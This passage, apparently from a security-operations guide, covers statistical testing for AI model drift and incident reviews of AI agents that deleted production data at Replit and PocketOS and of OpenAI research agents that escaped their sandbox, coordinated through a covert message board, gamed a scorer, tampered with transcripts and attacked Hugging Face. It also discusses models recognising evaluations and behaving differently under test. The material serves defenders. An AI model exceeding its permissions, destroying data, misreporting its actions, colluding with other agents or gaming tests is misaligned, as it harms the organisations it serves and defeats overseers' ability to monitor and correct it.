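This explains why a person comparing a handful of answers could have noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, while most customers cannot detect changes in rare behaviors. Among rare behaviors, one that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many answers to test. Kaplan gives the same figure of about 4,000 for a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, and notes that many published rates for misaligned behavior in open models are below 1%. A customer worried about such a rare behavior should raise the starting rate by writing prompts that are more likely to provoke it. The test would then measure how the model behaves under pressure, so the rate would not predict how often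 the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

The customer must also collect this many reference answers in advance, while the old version is still available.

#### Repeated prompts

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if the customer sends each prompt ten times. A prompt that triggers the behavior once will probably trigger it again. If each prompt has *m* answers and the correlation between them is *r*, the customer needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many answers. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the customer needs 2.8 times as many, or about 1,650 answers instead of 590, spread over 165 prompts.

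Rewording a question adds only a little precision. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and found that the correlation between them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Adding new questions is usually better than running the old ones more times. Sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing their answers prompt by prompt also recovers some of the lost precision, because a hard prompt is hard for both versions.

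#### Daily testing

A 5% false alarm rate is reasonable for a test used in one investigation, but a test run every day at that rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. If the daily results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first two weeks would be about 51%. Testing ten traits separately each day would produce about 180 false alarms a year, and analysts would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

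One correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For a year of daily tests on one trait, each day's threshold becomes about 0.014%, the 1.96 in the formula rises to 3.81, and the customer needs about 1,600 answers a day instead of 590. This limits the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5%, which is stricter than most SOCs need.

A cheaper approach is to confirm each alarm before anyone acts on it. The first test keeps its 5% threshold, and a positive result triggers a second test with new answers and a part of the reference sample that the first test didn't use. Both tests would give a false alarm on the same day only 0.25% of the time, or about once a year. This can delay detection, because two tests with 80% power both detect a real change only 64% of the time, but they can still catch a lasting change the next day.

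Chauvin and colleagues faced the same problem with hourly tests. They reported a change only when the test score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum. They suggest that control charts, which add up small deviations over time, might do better.

### Whether the change matters

A SOC should check whether a model has changed separately from whether the change matters. Log probability tracking is good for detecting changes but useless for judging their importance, since a model's reply to the letter "x" isn't evidence of whether the model is honest. An alarm might mean new values, new chips or a small software adjustment. Because the tracking is cheap, it is best used to decide when to run the full probe set that day instead of waiting for the next scheduled run.

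Statistical significance doesn't show whether a change matters. With 100,000 answers from each version, a rise in bad answers from 2.0% to 2.2% would pass the usual threshold. That rise could be serious if the answers are about drug doses but trivial if they are about film plots. The product owner should decide in advance how large an increase in each behavior is acceptable, because after an alarm people will be tempted to choose a limit that fits the result.

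A negative result should also be reported with a margin of error. If a customer finds 12 bad answers in 590 from each version of the model, the best estimate of the increase is zero, but the 90% confidence interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either way. The true rate could have risen from 2% to 3.4%. The ticket should record that the test ruled out an increase of more than about 1.4 points, which is more accurate than "no change".

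### Grading the answers with another model

Few organizations can have people read 1,200 answers for every test, so another language model usually grades them. A grader that makes the same mistakes on both versions usually won't create a false difference, but its mistakes can hide a real one.

Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. When the true rate of bad answers is 2%, the grader flags about 4.7% of all answers, and most of those are fine. When the true rate is 5%, it flags about 7.4%. The measured increase is smaller than the real one and false flags add noise, so the customer needs about 1,300 answers from each version instead of 590. Someone should also read a sample of flagged answers before the SOC tells the vendor that anything is wrong.

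Kaplan's results are more encouraging. When the grading model rescored the same 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and grading accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. Asking more questions would therefore have improved precision more than using a better grader. But the noise figures don't measure bias, and the same grading model recognized only 77% of the medical answers known to be harmful.

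The grader must stay the same. If the customer calls it through an alias, an update to the grader could look like drift in the assistant. The customer should pin the grader's version, keep every answer, and have one version of the grader score the old and new answers together. The customer should also check whether the grader reacts to style. If the grader tends to mark long answers as evasive, an update that makes the assistant wordier will also make it seem less honest.

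### Choosing probes for values

A probe set for values should cover the traits that matter in the organization's use of the model. The table gives a starting point for four of them.

| Trait | Example of a probe | Result to count |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A question whose answer is missing from the document supplied | The model invents an answer |
| Deference | A user who twice insists that a correct answer is wrong | The model abandons the correct answer |
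| Refusals | A clearly harmful request, and a harmless one that sounds risky | The model complies with the first or refuses the second |
| Respect for limits | A task with simulated tools, where the fastest route needs a permission the operator has withheld | The model takes that route anyway, or hides that it did |

Kaplan reviewed each question before use against criteria that other organizations could adopt. Reasonable reviewers should agree on the right answer. If that answer depends on who has authority, the system prompt should establish who has it, because a user can claim anything. A question in a chat should not ask the model to do something it can't do there, such as send an email. Kaplan also recommends avoiding questions that the model already passes or fails nearly every time, because they leave little room for a change to show.

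The traits need separate scores because an average can hide a large change in one of them. In an early run, Kaplan compared a small open model with a copy trained on subtly harmful medical advice. The copy's overall score across seven traits was 2.6 points lower, which was within the noise, but its tendency to decline extra resources and influence was about 18 points lower.

Reasoning settings matter even more. Kaplan trained another copy on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When this copy reasoned before answering, it declined extra resources almost as often as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it declined them 30 percentage points less often. An application that turns reasoning off to save money could therefore have a problem that the vendor's and customer's tests missed because they ran with reasoning on. The experiments used two small models and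 deliberately harmful training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a vendor's update. Testing with every reasoning setting the organization uses is still an easy precaution.

With thirty questions and six paraphrases of each, the smallest drift Kaplan's design could detect was about 3 points in a model that nearly always answered correctly, and 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. With 35 harmful requests and no paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points. Readings of an unchanged model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so a customer should run its probe set several times on a model it believes to be stable before trusting any alarm.

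### When the model recognizes the test

These experiments all assume that the model responds to a probe as it would to a customer, and that assumption is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported on December 2, 2026 that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or acted on the possibility.

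Models can recognize tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the research group IAPS, reports that in the institute's earlier testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A customer who searches the answers for remarks about being tested will miss most cases where the model recognized a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which two of the institute's researchers also worked on, measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each family of closed models, the newest release scored highest. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models, which had been far behind, nearly caught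 up within a few months.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which this recognition affected safety-related behavior, and one on open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose shifted its results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

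Other evidence suggests that the newest models are more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum writer peralice added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Anthropic's audits found that recognizing a test affected a real choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), however, cheema objects that the company gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse.

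Comparing two versions removes this problem only if both recognize the probes equally often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations but in only 2% of those it recognizes as tests, and an update leaves both rates unchanged. If the old version recognizes 30% of the probes, it will misbehave on 7.6% of them. If the new one recognizes 90%, it will misbehave on 2.8%. The probes would show a large improvement even though the model's behavior with customers had not changed. Kaplan found no sign that recognition affected the results, since the questions that looked most like tests drifted as much as the others. But those models were small, and there was no reason for them to behave differently when tested.

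The best available remedy is to build probes from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes removing identifying details from real conversations and having a new model continue them. A customer can do the same with its own past conversations if its privacy rules allow, and can send the probes through the live application at ordinary times of day. It can also compare the results with a monitor's findings from live transcripts. If probe results improve while real conversations don't, a likely explanation is that the model recognizes the probes.

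When a model recognizes that it is being tested, good results are also less reliable than bad ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. In replays of a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. An analyst whose probe catches an agent exceeding its permissions should therefore open a ticket, even if the agent's reasoning mentions a test.

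## Agents that destroyed data with valid credentials

In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents (agents that write and run software) went beyond their instructions on live systems and deleted production data that two companies relied on to run their businesses. Neither case involved an attacker. The agents already had, or found, credentials that the systems accepted.

### Replit in July 2025: a freeze that existed only in the chat

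Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, and Replit also hosted the app and its database. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and Tom's Hardware quotes an instruction to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". On the ninth day Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

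SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, but they did not change what it could do. SaaStr had not realized that the development and live versions of the app shared one database, and the agent could write to it. Replit also had no mode for discussing plans with the agent while its tools were off, so Lemkin could not safely keep talking to it during the freeze.

When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent confirmed it but falsely said that nobody could restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. SaaStr recovered its data, and according to Replit documentation quoted in The Stack, a rollback included database changes. A customer who believed the agent might not have tried to recover the data.

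Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Within days, Replit began separating development and production databases, and it now connects the agent's sessions to the development database by default. It also added a planning-only mode and gave the agent access to Replit's rollback documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Removing the agent's write access until someone lifts the freeze would be more reliable.

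### PocketOS in April 2026: a token from an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. An AI agent deleted its data on April 24, 2026, and press accounts have mixed up the companies involved. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates Cursor, the coding tool. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud. An analyst who relied on either account would have asked the wrong company for records.

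| Company | Its part in the incident | Evidence to ask it for |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Customer; wrote the project's rules and stored the token | Files and logs on the developer's machine |
| Anysphere | Makes Cursor, the tool that ran the agent | The session, its commands and its approval settings |
| Anthropic | Makes Claude Opus 4.6, the model in use | Model requests, if it kept them |
| Railway | Hosted the database | The deletion request, the token's permissions and the backups |

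PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, a code that lets one program act on another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command, which took nine seconds to delete a storage volume holding production data.

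The agent later quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Crane says this matches Cursor's published system prompt and PocketOS's own rules. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule doesn't literally cover a storage volume at a hosting company. Most people would understand that the rule applied there too, but a filter that looked only for forbidden git commands would not have blocked this command.

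Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. Crane complained that every Railway token had complete access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens were available and that this one had the widest scope, but acknowledged that the setup process made that scope the easiest to choose. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Railway's narrower tokens limit which workspace, project or environment a program can reach, while Crane also wanted to limit which operations it could perform.

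The backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. It said the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that it also keeps disaster backups at another site. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* includes Railway's confirmation of the recovery.

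Railway's customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to API deletions and to the deletion of backups. This is probably the most useful change either vendor made, because no analyst can respond in nine seconds. It would not have helped Lemkin, because Replit's agent deleted records through the database and left the storage in place. A delay also works only if someone notices the deletion in time, so the SOC should get an alert whenever anyone schedules a production volume for deletion.

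### An insider without a motive

Railway's system handled the deletion like any command from a person or a script. The token was valid and the operation was permitted, so there would have been no failed login, malware or exploit to trigger a typical alert. Security teams know this pattern from insider cases, in which an employee misuses access the company granted. Most companies now count agents as insiders, according to a survey of 600 security chiefs for the security company Trellix (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*).

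The comparison is useful for detection because an insider investigation looks for a gap between what someone's access allows and what their job requires. PocketOS had two such gaps. The agent used a token for managing domains to delete a volume, and its task in staging affected production. A SOC could write an alert for either gap, but it should limit such alerts to a few irreversible operations because AI-related alerts are already numerous. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that they rose 685% between February and June, and that 94.1% were noise.

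The comparison with an employee is less useful once the investigation begins. Investigators spend much of their time on an employee's possible motives, such as a grievance, debts or a new job with a competitor. An agent has no personal history to examine, but it usually leaves a transcript of everything it read and every command it ran. Analysts can also suspend an agent without building a case first, because doing so raises no employment issues. However, the same model may be running in dozens of other sessions with similar access.

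### Four explanations for one deletion

When the alert arrives, the analyst knows only that a valid identity deleted something. The table lists evidence that helps distinguish four possible causes. "The agent's own choice" means only that the model produced the action without anyone asking for it.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | The command came from an unfamiliar device or address, and no agent session contains it | The agent's transcript contains the same command at the same time |
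| Injected instructions | A file, web page or message that the agent read beforehand asks for the action | Nothing the agent read mentions the action or leads toward it |
| Ambiguous human request | The user asked for something like "clear out the old data", and the deletion fits one reading of it | The user set clear limits, or asked for something unrelated |
| The agent's own choice | The agent hit an obstacle and looked for a way around it, and nobody had asked for the action | The session is incomplete, or another explanation fits the records better |

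The quickest check is to compare the hosting company's log with the agent's transcript. If the deletion command appears in both at the same second, it is unlikely that a thief used the token directly. A thief could still have logged in as the developer and told the agent to delete the data, so the analyst should also check the developer's recent logins.

The tool's vendor will want specific evidence. In the Cursor forum thread *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, staff asked a customer for the conversation's request ID, the exact command, and whether the agent could run commands without approval. The approval setting shows whether a person had the chance to stop the command, but not whether they understood it. YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, which summarizes research on 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, says that users turn on automatic approval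 because they find hundreds of prompts per session unbearable, and that long commands often hide their real effect.

The transcript can also mislead the analyst. Many tools shorten the earlier conversation when a session gets long, and YoloFS notes that this can remove instructions. The user's warning would then appear in the stored chat but not in the text the model received just before it acted. As with Grok's system prompt, the analyst needs the complete text that went to the model.

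PocketOS fits the last row best because the agent met an obstacle, looked for a credential and deleted a volume that nobody had mentioned. Lemkin's instructions were clear too, and neither company reported any sign of injected text. But the companies didn't publish their full sessions, and most of what is known about the agents' steps comes from the customers. An analyst with the transcripts should still search them for injected text before closing the ticket.

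Even when the agent's own choice caused the incident, that choice is only part of the explanation. Both agents also had what OWASP calls excessive agency, which the ticket should record as a separate finding with its own owner.

### Suspend the access before changing the model

When an agent destroys data with valid credentials, the urgent job is to remove its access. Restoring the previous model was the remedy when GPT-4o began flattering people, but it would have achieved little at PocketOS. An older model would have had access to the same token, and changing the version would not have recovered any data.

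The analyst should first revoke the credential at the company that issued it, which stops further damage without disturbing the session. Disabling the agent's own account would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent used a token from Crane's Railway account. The team should then turn off the agent's tools and replace any other passwords and tokens the agent could have read on its machine.

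Before closing the session, the analyst should save it, including the commands, their results, the rules in force and the files the agent changed. The analyst should also call the hosting company immediately to ask it to stop any pending deletions and preserve all backups, including any the customer can't see. If the records show that the agent entered another organization's systems, that organization also needs to know. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

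A person, not the agent, should repair the damage, working on a copy where possible. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse. In the YoloFS study, one agent reported that it had just removed a directory "again" and told the user to restore it from a backup.

Revoking a credential can cause an outage if other programs use it. Revoking a token is a minor inconvenience if it only manages domains, but could stop the business if it also processes payments. Giving each agent its own identity avoids this problem. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders described in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), only 54.5% of organizations required and enforced separate identities. Just 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and about 46% could not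 easily produce a complete record of an agent's last 30 days.

The team can consider changing the model once access is under control, but a newer one may not be safer. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship when it deleted PocketOS's data. In July 2026, its successor Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). In September, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026, *'I broke something'*). Keeping the same version available also lets investigators replay the task in an isolated copy of the system.

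However, if several agents with unrelated tasks start exceeding their limits after the same update, the model becomes a more likely cause, and the SOC should pause every agent that uses that version.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive command without permission, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing", but the statement adds little to what the logs could show.

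A language model writes such an explanation after the event, from the text of the conversation, and has no reliable record of the calculations that produced the command. When the user is angry and the conversation contains a list of broken rules, the model is likely to apologize and repeat the rules, whatever caused the incident. Lemkin's question influenced the reply even more, because he asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and a model that tends to agree with its user would probably say yes.

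Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself. Parts of that diagnosis are easy to check. The agent said it had not read Railway's documentation, and the transcript would show whether it had opened the page. Its claim that it assumed the deletion would affect only staging is much harder to verify. Any reasoning in the transcript that the model wrote before it ran the command is better evidence, because nobody had yet asked for an explanation, though it may still be incomplete.

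The Replit case shows the danger of relying on an agent's account, because the agent's admission was true but its statement about recovery was false. In the YoloFS study's cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent overlooked the damage in 68%, apologized in 21% and lied in 11%, for example by describing recovery steps that never happened. An analyst can use an agent's statement as a list of things to check, but should not enter it in the ticket as the cause. Nor should the analyst enter words like "panicked" as the cause, because they describe a human state and don't explain the command.

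### How often this happens

Nobody has a reliable rate for these accidents. The largest collection of incidents without an attacker is in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 relevant cases. In 188 of them, an AI system directly harmed an organization without an outside attacker. A breakdown by type lists 65 incidents in which agents deleted data or destroyed code, 30 that disrupted services and 19 that cost money.

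The three main categories in the breakdown add up to 218, which matches neither the 344 nor the 188. Claude Opus 4.7 did the initial sorting and the researchers reviewed it by hand, but they don't report how often they disagreed with it. The PocketOS entry lists some data as permanently lost, although Railway had announced its recovery a month earlier. Another example, a leak of Sears customer records, seems to have been caused by a misconfigured database rather than an agent.

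Cyera also sells a product for controlling agents, which it promoted in July in *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), part of a series written for the launch. This gives the company a reason to define the problem broadly and emphasize its growth. The cases may still be accurate, and many have public reports. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. The use of coding agents also grew quickly in that period, so the number of accidents per task could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

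Other collections measure different things. The Orca AI Incident Archive, which includes attacks that used agents, had 354 agent security cases by September 22, 2026, with confirmed damage in 127, according to TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). YoloFS counted 158 confirmed incidents of file damage, but 205 of its 290 reports came from GitHub, where developers report bugs in public. Claude Code had the most reports, but that may only be because many people use it and report problems on GitHub. None of these collections includes deletions that companies fixed without disclosing them.

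Surveys reach some of those companies, but their questions are often very broad. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) covers a third survey, conducted for the email security company IRONSCALES.

| Company behind the survey | Respondents | Share reporting a problem | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders | 65% | Any action outside the agent's intended scope; 29% reported measurable impact |
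| IRONSCALES | 501 IT and security leaders | 77%, including 57% with a confirmed case | Acting on malicious, misleading or unauthorized content, so attacks count too |
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs | 95% | Insider risk from agents, which need not mean any damage |

All three companies sell security products, and the percentages rise as the definitions get looser. The percentages also count companies rather than agents, so they can be high even when the rate per agent is fairly low. If a company runs 50 agents that behave independently, and each has a 2% chance of acting out of scope in a year, the company has a 64% chance of at least one incident, close to the figure in the Cequence survey.

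A SOC can get a better estimate from its own records by counting the sessions its agents run, the destructive commands they attempt and how many of those commands a control blocks. The blocked commands are especially useful because they show how often an agent would have caused damage with wider permissions. In the Cequence survey, 35.6% of respondents had caught a near miss before it did serious harm, and few of those incidents are likely to appear in a public database.

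## Early signs read as routine faults: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026

A near miss is useful only if someone with the authority to act hears about it. Three times between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI staff noticed agents in the company's research environment getting around their limits, and each time the work carried on or soon resumed. On July 11, the agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

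OpenAI was training and testing these agents internally, without the safety filters and system prompts it uses in its products. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

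The case still bears on deployed models because OpenAI's responders had to sort alerts that any SOC might get, such as a network scan, an outage and an odd use of credentials. Companies also give deployed agents access to shared services and stored passwords, and sometimes assign them tasks that nobody can complete. OpenAI's product safeguards make a repeat less likely. Its technical report on the incident describes preliminary experiments in which the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. However, a customer that builds its own agent on the API may have neither that prompt nor that software.

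### Six triage decisions

The table sets out the decisions in order, using the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | How they classified it | What they did | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | No formal classification reported; the wider implications went unrecognized | No response reported | Leaders of the later incident response |
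| June 27 | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | Activity from a known evaluation | Let the evaluation run | The same leaders, who were still unaware of the messages in July |
| July 4–7 | A package service failed, and responders found intruders' accounts in it | A compromise of that service | Rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations | The same leaders, about the messages |
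| July 8–13 | No alert that led to action | None | Evaluations continued | OpenAI's responders and, at first, Hugging Face |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer | Both companies, about the source |
| July 19–20 | A security tool flagged unusual use of identities | Unexpected model behavior, at first unconnected to Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluations and traced the credentials | Hugging Face, until July 20 |

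### May: notes from agents with impossible tasks

The package service was Artifactory, made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install software without general internet access. On May 8 an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, wrote a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

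The first message dates from May 12, although OpenAI's records include a file from April 20. From May 13, other agents found such messages and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the messages.

Each sign had a routine explanation. A research team could take one for a badly built task, an infrastructure team for a stray file, and a network team for a permission that was too loose. Together, the signs showed that agents meant to work in isolation were sharing ways around their restrictions. The team that saw the messages and the internet access in late May had enough evidence to open a security ticket, because unauthorized internet access breaks policy whatever the agent was trying to do.

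The delay also affected the next model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for the "highly persistent" research model to June 11, when its agents could still read the messages. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had increased as training went on. A fault in the training environment had probably shaped the model's behavior.

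### June 27: knowing the source of an alert

On June 26, agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for openings. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

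OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, but the most likely reason is that people expect a model to scan systems during a hacking test. However, the agents were supposed to attack an assigned practice target, and Artifactory was not one. The responders had traced the scan to a known program, but they still needed to ask whether the test allowed it. A pause would have delayed the research by a few hours. Instead, the agents kept their administrator access for another week.

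Analysts at other companies will face this choice whenever an alert turns out to come from an approved agent. An analyst who says "It's only our coding assistant" has identified the account, but should keep the ticket open until someone has compared the action with the agent's task.

### July 4 to 7: a good repair of the wrong thing

Late on July 4, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorized user, unauthorized storage areas and add-ons that could run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator access and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI's published summary lists the rebuilt service under July 8, but its technical report says the new copy was online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and Wijk and colleagues also give July 6. The rebuild happened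 to erase the message board.

The responders had removed the agents' route without changing the agents or their tasks. This would have been a good response to an outside attacker, who loses access when the defender closes the hole. But these intruders were agents in OpenAI's own evaluations, which OpenAI restarted on July 7.

The leaders of this response did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Information had therefore failed to travel within incident response as well as from research to security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weak escalation contributed to the incident. A search of recent tickets for "Artifactory" might have turned up the June alert, if somebody had recorded it properly. Anyone who saw both tickets could sensibly have required an alert on unexpected writes to the rebuilt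 service before a restart.

### July 8 to 13: the channel returns

Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8. That day they also rebuilt the message board, this time using the names of folders they created in Artifactory as messages. OpenAI dates the new board to 16:01 UTC, while Wijk and colleagues date it to about 23:00. They seem to count different events as the start, since an agent created its first test folders about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. Three hours after that request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

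Impossible tasks again drove much of the activity. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers, but assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This explanation is better supported for the main attack because it draws on the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI's summary largely agrees.

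Some agents also noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and that the attack was arguably unauthorized, but went on anyway. A few refused. OpenAI already had monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these evaluations.

The published counts measure different things, which explains most of the apparent disagreement between them.

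| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents | Agents that used the main message board from July 8 to 13 | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 agents | Those that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
| More than 70,000 | Messages and files on the board, about 6,000 of them files | Wijk and colleagues |
| 41 servers | Hugging Face production servers on which agents ran code | OpenAI |
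| About 17,600 actions | Attackers' actions that Hugging Face could recover | Hugging Face |

Hugging Face first reported "more than 17,000" events and refined the count in a later technical timeline. That timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers July 9 to 13 but puts the time inside Hugging Face at roughly two and a half days. The durations differ because the agents were still preparing on July 9 and 10. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day and dates 4,914 of the actions to those two days. The agents had taken over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they launched much of the attack from there. They first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's own servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11.

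### How far the records can be trusted

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also made the record of a tool's output differ from what really happened. The examples were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at human readers. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That seems inconsistent with the false outputs in transcripts it gave to the investigators, though the two accounts may be describing different logs. Either way, tampering is another reason to compare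 an agent's transcript with a log the agent can't access.

The investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the only account of who knew what in May, June and July comes from OpenAI, though state attorneys general have begun asking questions.

### The intrusion as Hugging Face saw it

As far as it could tell, Hugging Face was dealing with an attacker. Its detection system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, identified the compromise by connecting several of them. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. It then published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16.

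The agents did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its first response was slower than it wanted. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Much of the activity had died down by then because a large share of the agents had stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. A team that sees an attack fade after a containment step should check when the activity began to fall before concluding that the step caused it.

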